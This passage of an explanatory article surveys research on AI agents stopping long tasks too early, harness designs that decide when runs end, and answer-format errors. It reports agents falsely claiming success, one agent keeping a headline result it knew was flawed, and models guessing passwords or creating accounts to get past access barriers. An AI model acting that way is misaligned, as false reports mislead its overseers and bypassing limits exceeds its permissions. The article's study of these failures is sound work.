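After giving a final answer, an agent had to confirm that it wanted to stop. The harness's confirmation prompt explained that the agent could keep working instead. The instructions allowed an agent to end an incomplete task if it listed what remained and explained why it was stopping, so it could stop early without falsely claiming success.

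Liu and colleagues then looked for final answers that failed with under a quarter of the local goals met and over half the tool allowance unused:

| Task size (tokens) | Share of failed final answers | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 64,000 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Up to 128,000 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Up to 256,000 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| Up to 512,000 | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| Up to 1 million | 54.0% | 36.3% |

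The exact cut-off matters little. At the largest size, the share of failed answers is 58.9% with a threshold of 40% for the unused allowance and 47.5% with a threshold of 60%.

Agents rarely ran out of tool calls. Of the 2,826 failed runs across all sizes, 169 (6%) hit the limit, while 2,558 (91%) ended with the agent giving a final answer.

Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped earliest. In its failed final answers on the largest tasks, it had met a median of 1.2% of the goals and left a median of 96.1% of its allowance unused. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 17.1% and 53.9%. The other three models, taken together, also stopped with little done and most of their allowance left in about 41% of their failed final answers on these tasks.

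In one of the largest documentation tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of 81 pages, using 172 of the 1,715 tool calls it was allowed. It submitted a final answer, received the confirmation question and submitted again without doing any more work. At the same rate of about 16 calls per page, all 81 pages would have taken roughly 1,270 calls, well within the limit.

At least one current model can keep going in the same harness. Grok 4.6 completed all 256 bookings in one of the largest logistics tasks, making 3,571 tool calls, 170 of which returned errors.

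Many runs failed for other reasons. In 656 runs, agents met at least three quarters of the local goals but not all. On the largest finance tasks, DeepSeek met 85.0% of its goals but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. In the social media tasks, agents sometimes copied a script's output correctly into the next step, which rejected it because a required source was missing or the audience figures didn't match the current ones.

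### Time-outs in long terminal tasks

Most failed runs in another benchmark hit the time limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a faulty data-processing program. Agents had 90 minutes per task. Code scored each subtask from 0 to 1, and a run passed if the weighted average of its subtask scores was at least 0.95.

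The benchmark appeared in July 2026. In the October version, Grok 4.5 had the highest pass rate, at 28.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 at 15.2% each. The average was 6.4%. When a pass required a perfect score, Grok's rate fell to 19.6%, and ten models passed nothing. The test included no Claude models and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best current agents may do better.

Of 660 failed runs, 79% ran out of time, 19% ended because the agent stopped by itself, and 3% ended because of software errors. Since 50 of the 782 runs passed, there should be 732 failures, 72 more than this breakdown covers.

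The limits probably explain much of the contrast with SkillHorizon, where only 6% of failed runs used up their tool calls. A short time limit stops many agents before they can quit early on their own. Rates of premature termination are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks with different limits.

The runs that timed out were usually far from finished. Their average score ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model, so a few more minutes would rarely have been enough. Average scores varied more among the runs that agents ended early. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11 on these runs, while its successor, Kimi K2.7 Code, averaged 0.51.

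In 14 early exits, the agent had scored at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call these false finishes and attribute them to weak self-verification. But seven of them came from different models working on the same legal task, and each stopped with about 20 minutes left, so the cause may lie more in the task than in the models. Most of the points in this benchmark come from hidden tests, and the visible checks cover only simple cases, so an agent can pass every visible check and still lose points on the hidden tests.

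### Building software from an empty folder

Ding, Long and colleagues (2025), in *NL2Repo-Bench*, separated agents that declared the work finished too soon from agents that never declared it finished. In each of the 104 tasks, the agent got an empty folder and a specification for a Python library, which it had to build in full without further human help. The specifications averaged about 18,800 tokens. The researchers then ran the original library's tests, which the agent hadn't seen.

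They counted a run as early termination if the agent declared the task finished in fewer than 100 turns. They counted it as a non-finish if the agent never made that declaration, either because it stopped to wait for the user or because it ran out of time. Three models had very different patterns:

| Model | Early termination | Non-finish | Average turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |
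| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |

GPT-5 often set up part of the library and then waited for confirmation that never came. Many of these stops would have been ordinary pauses if a user had been present. Qwen3 more often declared unfinished work complete.

The 100-turn threshold is a crude test, because an agent could finish a small library in 80 turns or declare a half-built one complete after 150. But short runs did tend to lower scores. When the researchers limited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a fixed number of turns, its score rose steadily as they raised the limit from 50 to 200, then levelled off.

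Taking more turns doesn't always lead to a better result either. Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns, the most of any model, and passed 22.7% of the tests. All of these models are from 2025, and newer ones may stop less often.

### The same model in another harness

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest overall success rate in SkillHorizon's main test, at 18.6%. Liu and colleagues then ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's own agent harness, on 50 of the finance tasks, ten of each size. They kept the tool allowance and the reasoning setting the same.

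| Outcome of the 50 tasks | Main harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 9 | 42 |
| Final answer that failed | 38 | 8 |
| Tool calls exhausted | 3 | 0 |

The success rate rose from 18% to 84%, so the model was capable of most of the tasks it had failed. Its low score in the main test wasn't due to the model alone.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the harness made the difference. In Codex, the model called business operations directly through MCP, while in the main harness it had to write each batch of calls as a JSON object and work through an extra layer of tools. The two setups also reached the model by different routes and shortened long histories differently. Finding the cause would require changing these one at a time.

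The result is also weaker evidence about early stopping than it looks. In the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol met 86% to 94% of its local goals in finance at every task size, including sizes where it completed no tasks, so Codex probably helped it finish work that was already nearly complete. The experiment covered only finance, so it is unknown whether Codex would also have kept the model working past page 11 of 81.

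The ranking of the five models may depend on the harness too. The experiment didn't include the other four models, which might also have improved in a harness built for them. A developer whose agent keeps stopping early should rerun some of the failed tasks in a second harness before switching models.

Some models are less sensitive to a change of harness. In NL2Repo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% in three harnesses, and Ding and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more than the harness. But in their own tests, Gemini 3 Pro got stuck in loops so often in the main harness that they moved it to another one.

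### Why agents stop early

One proposed cause of early stopping is that the agent mistakes one stage for the whole task. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026), Fei, Liu and colleagues gave agents 100 research tasks with six stages, from planning a study to reviewing the finished report. One run ended after four turns with only the planning done.

Such stops seem to have been uncommon in that study. The researchers recorded 12,712 failures in 800 runs. Stopping early, fiddling with minor settings and sticking with a failed approach together made up about 3% of them. Every run had fixed limits on time and tokens, and the researchers say pressure on resources may have contributed.

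Fei and colleagues attribute the failures they found to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. But six of the eight used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the model from those of the harness.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that agents tend to stop just after handing in a piece of work, and confusion about stages would help explain this. That explanation fits Gemini 3.8 Flash in SkillHorizon less well. Its failed answers on the largest tasks met a median of 1.2% of the goals, so the model had usually not completed even one stage.

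A second explanation is that the agent falsely believes it has finished. The clearest evidence comes from *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents in simulated physical spaces. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. When agents did reach the goal, they reported it within two steps on average, so they could usually recognise real success.

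Advani found something similar on AppWorld's everyday app tasks, where false success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Agents would look up information, change nothing and report that the task was done. This was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed success after little exploration.

Ding and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Thinking concludes from its own reasoning that its code works, without running it. They didn't test this directly.

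Agents sometimes know that their work is inadequate, so false belief can't explain every case. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues analysed, the agent identified a serious flaw in its work and delivered the conclusion anyway. One agent reported that a simple model for forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems beat a neural network by 22.4%. The network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. It could have fixed the comparison by changing one line, but it left the claim at the top of the abstract.

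Habits from training on short tasks are a third possible cause. A model that learned mostly from short exchanges with people might do one piece of work and then wait for a reply. This does little harm in a chat, because the user can type "continue". GPT-5's behaviour in NL2Repo-Bench fits this explanation, and Ding and colleagues conclude that the model is better suited to working with a person than to working alone.

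SkillHorizon offers some indirect support. Its documentation tasks repeat much the same procedure for every page, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash met 98.9% of its goals on the smallest of these tasks and 32.8% on the largest. The drop seems to have come more from the length of the task than from the difficulty of any single page. But a long history can also make a model less accurate, whatever its training. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would train one copy of a model on short tasks and another on long ones, then compare when each stops.

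The fourth cause is "context anxiety". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early when it detected that its context window was nearly full. Anthropic's engineers responded by adding context resets to the harness.

When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic gives no figures for how often either model stopped early, but the case shows that developers should retest such a workaround with each new model, because it may add overhead without preventing anything.

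Context anxiety also can't explain why agents stop long before the context window is full. SkillHorizon's harness summarised the history once it reached about 200,000 tokens, out of a capacity of 480,000. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 11 of 81 pages, before its history had reached that threshold.

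## Deciding when a run should end

Agents often misjudge when to end a long run, so a developer may want to take some of that decision away from them. There are four ways to do this, from weakest to strongest:

1. Write down what counts as done.
2. Turn that definition into a list of requirements, and have the agent attach evidence to each one.
3. Have the harness check the list and refuse to end the run while any item is open.
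4. Have the harness restart runs that end early and cut off runs that are no longer worth their cost.

An agent can ignore a written definition or a list, but a refusal or a cut-off takes effect whether or not the agent judges the task finished.

### A list for 20 records

Suppose the company in the sales example wants the registration numbers of its 20 suppliers. "Look up our suppliers' registration numbers" doesn't settle whether 15 would be enough, or what to do about a supplier that the agent can't find. A better instruction defines the finished work:

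"The file suppliers.csv has one row for each of the 20 suppliers. Each row has either the number shown on the supplier's page in the public register or a blank and the reason the number is unavailable. Use only the register, web archives and the suppliers' own websites. Do not pay for anything or create accounts."

Ordinary code then makes a list of 20 items from the company's own supplier records, so the agent can't shorten it. Every item starts as "open". The agent can change it to "obtained" or "unavailable", but only with evidence. Three of the numbers turn out to be impossible to get, and the finished list looks like this:

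| Supplier | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6, 8–11, 13–17, 19 and 20 | Obtained | A saved register page for each, with the supplier's name and number |
| 7 | Unavailable | The page returned 404. Searches of the register, a web archive and the supplier's website found no number |
| 12 | Unavailable | The page requires a login, which the user hasn't provided. The other permitted sources don't have the number |
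| 18 | Unavailable | The page returned 503 on the first call and on three spaced retries. The other permitted sources don't have the number |

The harness can check all of this. For an obtained number, it tests whether the number in the file appears on the saved page next to the right name. For an unavailable number, it looks for the failed calls in its own record of the run rather than the agent's account. A single timeout wouldn't be enough to close an item, because a retry might succeed.

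Suppose the agent tries to finish after supplier 11. The harness replies that suppliers 12 to 20 are still open, and the run continues. When the agent tries again, 17 items are obtained, three are unavailable and none are open, so the harness accepts this answer:

"I found registration numbers for 17 of the 20 suppliers. Supplier 7's page no longer exists, and I found no archived copy. Supplier 12's page needs a login, which you would have to provide. The register returned a server error for supplier 18 on all four attempts, so it may be worth trying again tomorrow. I left these three blank in the file."

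The harness should record this run as 17 out of 20, not simply as a success. Without the "unavailable" status, the harness would accept only a full set of 20 numbers, and the agent would have to invent the three missing ones or keep searching until its budget ran out.

Some evidence suggests that written plans affect when agents stop, although a plan doesn't necessarily list every requirement. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Wang (2026) varied the parts of a simple coding harness with four models. Planning changed where runs stopped. It made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger models it mainly saved money and had little effect on accuracy.

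### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's November 2025 engineering article *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a harness built around a list of this kind. The harness was meant to help agents build software that took more work than fits in one context window. Each new session began with no memory of the previous one.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed in two ways when Anthropic gave it only a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai". It tried to build the whole application at once, ran out of context partway through a feature, and left the next session to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done.

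Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different prompt from the rest. This session, the initializer, doesn't build the application. It creates:

- a script that sets up the project
- a progress file, in which each session logs what it did
- a first commit (a saved version) in git, so later sessions can see what has changed
- a list of features that expands on the user's request, each marked as failing

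For the claude.ai clone, the list had over 200 features. One was that the "New Chat" button creates a fresh conversation. Its entry had five steps for testing this, such as clicking the button and verifying that the new conversation appears in the sidebar, followed by `"passes": false`. A session could therefore see from the list how much of a half-built application was missing.

Each later session reads the progress file and the git history, makes some progress, and leaves the code in a state that another developer could build on. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of the design, adds that a session works on one feature at a time and must not remove or edit the tests. The agent tests the application with browser automation tools such as Puppeteer. Ahmed explains in *Anthropic's Agent Harness Design Changed How I Think* that the agent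 marks a feature as passing only after checking it from end to end in the browser, using it as a person would. A function behind the "New Chat" button can work even when the button isn't connected to it.

Anthropic stored the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a simple text format. But the format doesn't prevent an agent from damaging the list (AI Engineer, 2026). The agent also marks its own features as passing. A stricter harness would keep the list where the agent can't edit it and run the tests itself. Anthropic's article is an engineer's account, not a controlled experiment, so it is unclear how much each part of the design helped.

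The progress file also lets the harness clear the context window without losing track of the work. The alternative is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary so the same agent can continue. Anthropic found that compaction alone didn't eliminate Claude Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety. A new agent that starts from the progress file doesn't have this problem, but the file has to contain everything the agent needs.

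### Refusing to let the agent stop

A stop hook is code that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to end the run. It either lets the run end or sends the agent a message and has it continue. Anthropic mentions a popular version called the "Ralph Wiggum" method, which uses hooks or scripts to keep an agent working in a loop.

The hook needs to check a real condition. SkillHorizon's harness only asked agents to confirm that they wanted to stop, and GPT-5.6 Sol still abandoned most of its documentation pages. A hook that counted the pages would have blocked it from stopping. The mechanical parts test also supports checking a real condition, since agents' claims to have finished became much more reliable once the agents had to see the final measurements first.

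There is less evidence on hooks that refuse every stop. *Long-Horizon Scaling* cites two benchmarks that used them. In Infrathon, a hook pushed agents to continue after they had declared their work complete, and their scores rose by 7% to 25% in only three selected runs. EdgeBench never accepts an agent's decision to stop. Of the gains its models made between hours two and twelve, 31% to 43% came after hour six. Long runs can stay productive, but EdgeBench has no matching runs in which the same agents were free to stop.

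### What happens when agents quit

The best evidence on restarts also comes from *Long-Horizon Scaling*, which analyses recorded runs from two benchmarks. In AutoLab, agents do research and engineering tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips. The paper uses 665 AutoLab runs by seven models on 36 tasks, with time limits of two to 12 hours. It also uses 1,517 runs from FrontierSWE by nine models on 34 software tasks, with a limit of 20 hours. Both benchmarks grade the agent's submissions during the run and keep the best score.

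On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after using about a third of the available time. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the deadline, typically about halfway through. FrontierSWE doesn't record the reasons, but nearly all of these runs ended shortly after a graded submission.

The agents rarely stopped because of the time. On AutoLab, 86.7% of the final messages in runs that agents ended claimed that the work was complete, while 3.4% mentioned time. Agents checked the clock in only one run in ten. Agents also didn't wait for a good result before stopping. Their last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs.

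In about 11% of the stops, the agent hadn't decided to end the run. It announced its next step but ended its turn before taking it, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. A stop hook that replied "continue" might have rescued many of these runs.

To find out what the agents gave up by stopping, the researchers looked at other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score when the agent stopped but kept going. By the deadline, these runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

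### Restarting after an early stop

The benchmarks had graded the work during the runs, so the researchers could calculate what the runs would have scored under different harness rules. They simulated a restart by switching to another recorded run of the same model on the same task. On FrontierSWE, they mostly used the 724 runs with a complete record of grades.

| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
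|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits, and keep the best result | A single run | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Restart when the agent quits, and keep the last result | A single run | −7.7 | −8.6 |
| Replace a working run with a fresh one after 10% of the budget | Letting it continue | −5.8 | −5.1 |
| Restart when the agent quits or goes 20% of the budget without improving | Restarting only when it quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |

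Restarting the agent when it quit added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, with the same time limit per task. The FrontierSWE gain was 3.1 points when all 1,517 runs were included. The restarted runs took longer, using time the agent would have left unused, equal to about a quarter of the limit on AutoLab and a fifth on FrontierSWE.

A developer could also divide that time into several short runs of fixed length. In the same working time, restarting did about as well as the best such split on AutoLab and 9.6 points better on FrontierSWE. With restarting, the developer also doesn't have to guess in advance how long each run should be.

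Restarts helped most with the models that stopped earliest. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used only 21% of their allowed time on AutoLab, and restarting them raised their scores by 13.4 and 7.3 points. Of the seven models, these two had the smallest gains relative to the time allowed but the largest relative to the time they worked, so their low scores came largely from stopping early.

The harness has to keep the best result from all the attempts, because a fresh run starts from nothing and may run out of time before it matches the run it replaced.

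Restarts are suitable only for work that is safe to repeat, which rules out runs that have already sent emails or made payments. In the supplier example, a restart would lose the numbers already found, so it would be better to give a new session the list and have it continue from the first open item.

### Headroom

In the replays, giving up on a run once it stopped improving lost points. This rule treats a run stuck near the top the same as one stuck far below it.

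A rule based only on the time since the last improvement would have stopped two AutoLab runs, one of which went on to gain 22.7 points and the other 1.0. Both runs were by the same GLM model on the same task, had used 35% of their time, and had not improved for about a tenth of the budget. At that point, the first run had a score of 65 and the second had 91.

The researchers call the missing information headroom, the distance between a run's best score and a reference score representing what a good run can achieve on the task. If the reference score is 92, the two runs have headroom of 27 points and 1 point.

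The longer a run had gone without improving, the less likely it was to improve in the next step, although this effect was small and uncertain on AutoLab. A long wait didn't make the next improvement any smaller, but headroom did predict the size of that improvement. When a run 10 points behind others of the same model on the same task next improved, it gained 6.5 points more on AutoLab and 8.7 points more on FrontierSWE. Over the next tenth of the budget, including steps with no improvement, it gained 2.4 points more on AutoLab and 3.0 points more on FrontierSWE.

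### A rule for cutting off runs

The researchers turned this into a stopping rule. At regular intervals, the harness looks at how much other models' runs gained from a similar position, and ends the run if that gain is too small for the time it would take:

stop if G(R − B, t) / T(R − B, t) < λ

Here B is the run's best score so far and R is the reference score, so R − B is the headroom. The time already used is t. G is the average number of points that other models' runs gained over the next tenth of the budget, starting from similar headroom and time used. T is the average time those runs spent in that tenth, as a share of the full budget. The developer chooses λ, the lowest acceptable rate of gain.

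Suppose λ is 20 points per full budget. If runs like the one at 65 gained an average of 4 points over the next tenth of the budget, their rate was 4 / 0.1 = 40, which is above λ, so the run continues. If runs like the one at 91 gained an average of 0.5 points over the next tenth, their rate was 5, which is below λ, so the run stops.

In the replays, the harness also started a fresh run if the agent quit by itself. With an average of half the budget per task, this method scored 5.9 points higher on AutoLab and 5.4 higher on FrontierSWE than the best simpler rules, which included single runs, fixed splits and restarts after quitting. The advantage was about the same when the researchers chose the settings on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. Using the time since the last improvement instead of headroom reduced the advantage to 2.6 and 1.2 points.

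The rule helped most with models that keep working after they have stopped making progress, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gained 14.2 points on AutoLab. Models that quit early gained little from it because they mainly needed restarts.

The rule needs an automatic grader to score the work as it progresses and a reference score, which the researchers set at the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the same task. A one-off task usually has no such grader and no scores from other models. When the researchers instead used the highest possible score as the reference and estimated the gains from other tasks, the advantage on AutoLab fell to 2.4 points. This substitute didn't work on FrontierSWE, where even good runs score far below the maximum.

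A requirement list can partly fill this gap. In the supplier example, the score is the number of closed items out of 20, so the headroom is the number of open items. This number distinguishes an agent stuck with one supplier left from one stuck with 12, but it can't be used to predict how long the next item will take.

These gains all come from replaying recorded runs. The replays assume that agents would work the same way with less time, which is plausible because they rarely check the time. The replays don't account for the resources needed to grade runs and set up restarts. They also can't be used to compare a restart with a stop hook, because neither benchmark includes runs in which an agent that quit was made to continue. A developer with a grader could try both on a few tasks.

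### Predicting the result before the end

Another way to save time is to predict from an unfinished run whether it will succeed. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, tried this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported problems in real software. Their system starts several attempts at a task and pauses them partway. A model then writes scoring criteria for the task and the stage of the work, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug or tested its change. It scores every attempt on these criteria, citing evidence from the record, and the harness continues only the most promising ones. The harness also drops any attempt whose score has fallen since the previous pause.

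The table shows the share of tasks solved when each method had to choose among eight attempts:

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Best earlier method | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Yao and colleagues' system | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

With Nemotron, the system used about 9 million tokens per task, compared with 26 million for the best earlier method, which waits for all eight attempts to finish. With Qwen, it saved very few tokens. A single Nemotron attempt used only about 3 million tokens, about a third of what the system used.

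These predictions are better for choosing between attempts than for stopping a single run. The system only has to rank attempts at the same task correctly, so its scores needn't correspond to any particular chance of success. The ranking is also far from perfect. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues used similar scores to train a model, and the scores agreed with the final results on only about 60% to 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

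Asking the agent itself is no safer, given how overconfident models were about their failing runs in BAGEN.

### When agents continue for too long

Measures that keep agents working can also make them waste time. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, produced both problems in the same small model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it to imitate recorded runs of a stronger model on command-line tasks, and made four versions by cutting the recordings off at different lengths. Each version then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks:

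| Length of recording used | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 tokens | 78 | 24 |
| About 8,000 tokens | 97 | 25 |
| About 12,000 tokens | 111 | 29 |
| About 16,000 tokens | 110 | 26 |

The version trained on the shortest recordings tended to stop too early. All four versions were trained on the same underlying recordings and only the cut-off differed, so this result supports the idea that training on short examples causes agents to stop too soon.

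Training on the longest recordings had the opposite effect, which the researchers call over-persistence. Successful runs took an average of 12.7 rounds of commands, up from 10.8 with the 12,000-token version. The harm was mostly wasted steps. The version trained on the longest recordings also solved three fewer tasks, but over-persistence may not be the reason, because longer recordings are generally harder to learn from.

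Training on selected long recordings worked better than training on all of them. Dang and colleagues first trained the model on the short openings, then added only the continuations to which it already assigned the highest probability. This raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126 and the number of tasks solved in at least six of the eight attempts from nine to 14.

An agent that keeps working after the task is done can also spoil good work, just as models that reread their answers sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones. The simplest protection is to save a copy whenever the work passes its checks and submit the best copy at the end.

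A stop hook that allows no exceptions can also trap an agent in an endless loop. If supplier 18's page is down for a week and the hook accepts only a number, the agent will keep requesting the page until someone stops paying for the run. This can get expensive, as with the weekend of unlimited retries that cost $2,400.

A harness with a stop hook therefore also needs fixed limits on time, tool calls, spending and the number of times the hook can refuse to let the agent stop. For example, if the agent tries to stop twice without closing another item, the harness can end the run and report the remaining items as open. With that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's documentation run might have ended just as early, but the user would have received it marked as incomplete.

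Pressure to finish can also lead an agent to bypass deliberate limits. Supplier 12's number is behind a login, and an agent that can't end the run without it has a reason to guess a password or create an account. In its test with access barriers, OpenAI found that some models tend to do this even without a hook. The instruction to continue should therefore state what the agent may not do, and the hook should count a blocked item as closed. Where possible, the harness should also enforce the limits in code, for example by giving the agent an account that can read the register but can't make payments.

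## Giving the answer in the required format

An agent can stop at the right time with the right result and still fail because the result is in the wrong form. Suppose the company in the sales example has an accounting program that reads the report. The instruction asks for a JSON file called `reports/2026-09.json`, with the month, the total as a number in whole euros, and the currency. The correct file contains:

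`{"month": "2026-09", "total": 36000, "currency": "EUR"}`

Four kinds of error can spoil it:

| Error | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The output doesn't parse | The agent leaves out the closing brace, or writes "Here is the report:" above the JSON | A JSON parser |
| The output parses but breaks the schema | The total is the text `"36,000"` instead of the number `36000` | A schema validator |
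| The form is valid, but the unit, precision, file name or location is wrong | The total is `40000`, the figure in dollars, or the file is in another folder | A rule written for this task |
| The agent had the right result but lost it while putting the answer together | The agent works out 36,000, then copies August's total into the file | A comparison with the tool results |

A parser and a schema validator would both accept a total in the wrong currency or from the wrong month. Only code that checks the total against the task's requirements can catch these errors.

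All of these errors are probably more likely in long runs. The format usually appears in the first message, but the agent writes its answer after hundreds of tool results. Those results have their own field names, units and date styles, which the model may copy. If the harness has replaced the early history with a summary, the summary may omit details such as the required number of decimal places.

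*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 20 biology projects, in which agents turned raw data from published studies into result files. The average run took 695 turns and 6.8 hours. The study's category for format violations covers a wrong file name, location, index column, required column, data type or unit.

Claude Opus 5 ranked seventh with a score of 0.406, largely because of formatting errors on three tasks. In one, it replaced required column names such as `col0_gene_id` with its own labels, like "Col-0", and the grading program treated the columns as missing. Without those three tasks, it would have ranked second with 0.455, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.458. Most of the other models got the format right on the same tasks, so these errors don't prove that the length of the runs was the cause.

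### How often failed runs contain format errors

Failed runs often contain format errors, but those errors may not have caused the failure. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025, published at the ICLR conference in 2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to label 1,634 recorded runs from three of the benchmarks. On AssistantBench (web research) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of scientific papers), agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of failed tasks. This figure covers all explicit instructions, not just those about format, and an agent that broke one may also have had the wrong result.

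*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 40 tasks each, using real calendars, email, notes and files. Of the failed runs, 75.0% had an invalid format, such as incorrect JSON, missing fields or wrong file names.

A run could have several kinds of error, though, and 95.4% of the failed runs had a missing or incorrect change to an application, such as a calendar event that the agent never created. Format alone can therefore account for at most 4.6% of the failures. The tasks were also strict by design, with exact rules for sorting, capital letters, dates and similar details.

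The share was much lower in *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), mainly because the researchers counted differently. Their agents had to find data on specialised websites, set the right filters and return a table. The researchers reviewed 156 failed runs and gave each one a single label, for the earliest error the agent didn't recover from. In 16 runs (10.3%), the label was "final answer composition", which means the agent found and understood the right data but made a mistake when combining, sorting or copying it.

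If an agent chose the wrong filter and later put a value in the wrong column, only the filter error counted. The scoring also ignored differences in punctuation, capital letters and date style. Composition errors were more common in tasks with official statistics, which required agents to combine several fields of census data into each row. They caused 11 of the 32 failures in those tasks.

A high rank for general tool use doesn't show that a model handles formats well. The fourth version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tests format sensitivity as well as web search and memory, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. But the leaderboard reports the format result separately and leaves it out of the total score, according to the online explainer *bfcl guide*.

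### When the benchmark is at fault

Sometimes an agent fails because the grader tests for something that isn't in the instructions. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used AI models to scan recorded runs for such flaws, and human reviewers checked a sample.

CORE-Bench's grader required an exact match. Some tasks didn't state how many digits to report, so correct numbers failed. In another task, the expected answer was "blue", and the grader rejected both "light blue" and the code for a matching colour. In SWE-bench Verified, some reasonable bug fixes failed because they didn't use a directory name that the instructions didn't give.

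The scans missed many of these flaws. GPT-5.4 found an estimated 25% of the runs that reviewers judged to have a clearly ambiguous format, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 45%. Together they found 61%, so the audit can't show how many format failures the benchmark caused.

The audit's findings account for at most part of the 60% figure. CORE-Bench was one of the two benchmarks behind that figure, but Kapoor and colleagues counted violations of explicit instructions, which wouldn't include giving the wrong number of digits when the task didn't specify one. Conflicting instructions are a likelier cause. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents had to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but under the harness's instructions, they had to return an answer and set a field to "false". Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader treated as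 their answer.

This defence doesn't work for Claude Opus 5's column names. The instructions listed the names, and most other models used them.

Companies can make the same mistakes as benchmark designers when they write tasks for agents. The instruction should state everything that the program receiving the answer checks, including units, rounding and file names, and the harness's prompt shouldn't contradict the instruction.

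### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for every token that would make the output invalid, then scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The next token is chosen from those that remain.

Suppose the agent has written `{"month": "2026-09", "total": ` and the schema requires a number next. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each number is one token. The model assigns a probability of 60% to `36000`, 20% to `40000` and 20% to a quotation mark, which would start a piece of text. Constrained decoding rules out the quotation mark, so the probabilities of the two numbers rise to 75% and 25%. The total is now certain to be a number, but the wrong number has become more likely along with the right one.

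Constrained decoding guarantees that a finished output fits the schema, but the values can still be wrong, and a length limit can cut the output off. It also controls only the text the model writes directly. If an agent writes a program that produces a table, as agents typically do in biology projects, constraining the agent's replies won't correct the table's column names.

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it can't. With the constraint, the probability of the correct answer Y is:

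P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Here P(Y) is the probability of Y without the constraint, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. Each Z is the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens at that step. In the example, Z is 0.8, and 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Since no Z can be greater than 1, the correct answer never becomes less likely. The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and that the schema permits the correct answer.

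In one experiment, six Qwen models had to join the last letters of several names. The models reasoned freely, and a larger model then extracted the answer from their reasoning. Constraining the extracted answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. When the models had to reason inside a JSON field instead, four of the six scored 13 to 21 points lower than with free reasoning and a constrained answer, one scored about the same, and one scored 6 points higher.

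Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found losses in very small models. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered simple questions about arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. In one condition, the prompt asked for JSON. In the other, the decoder enforced a schema that had room only for the answer:

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
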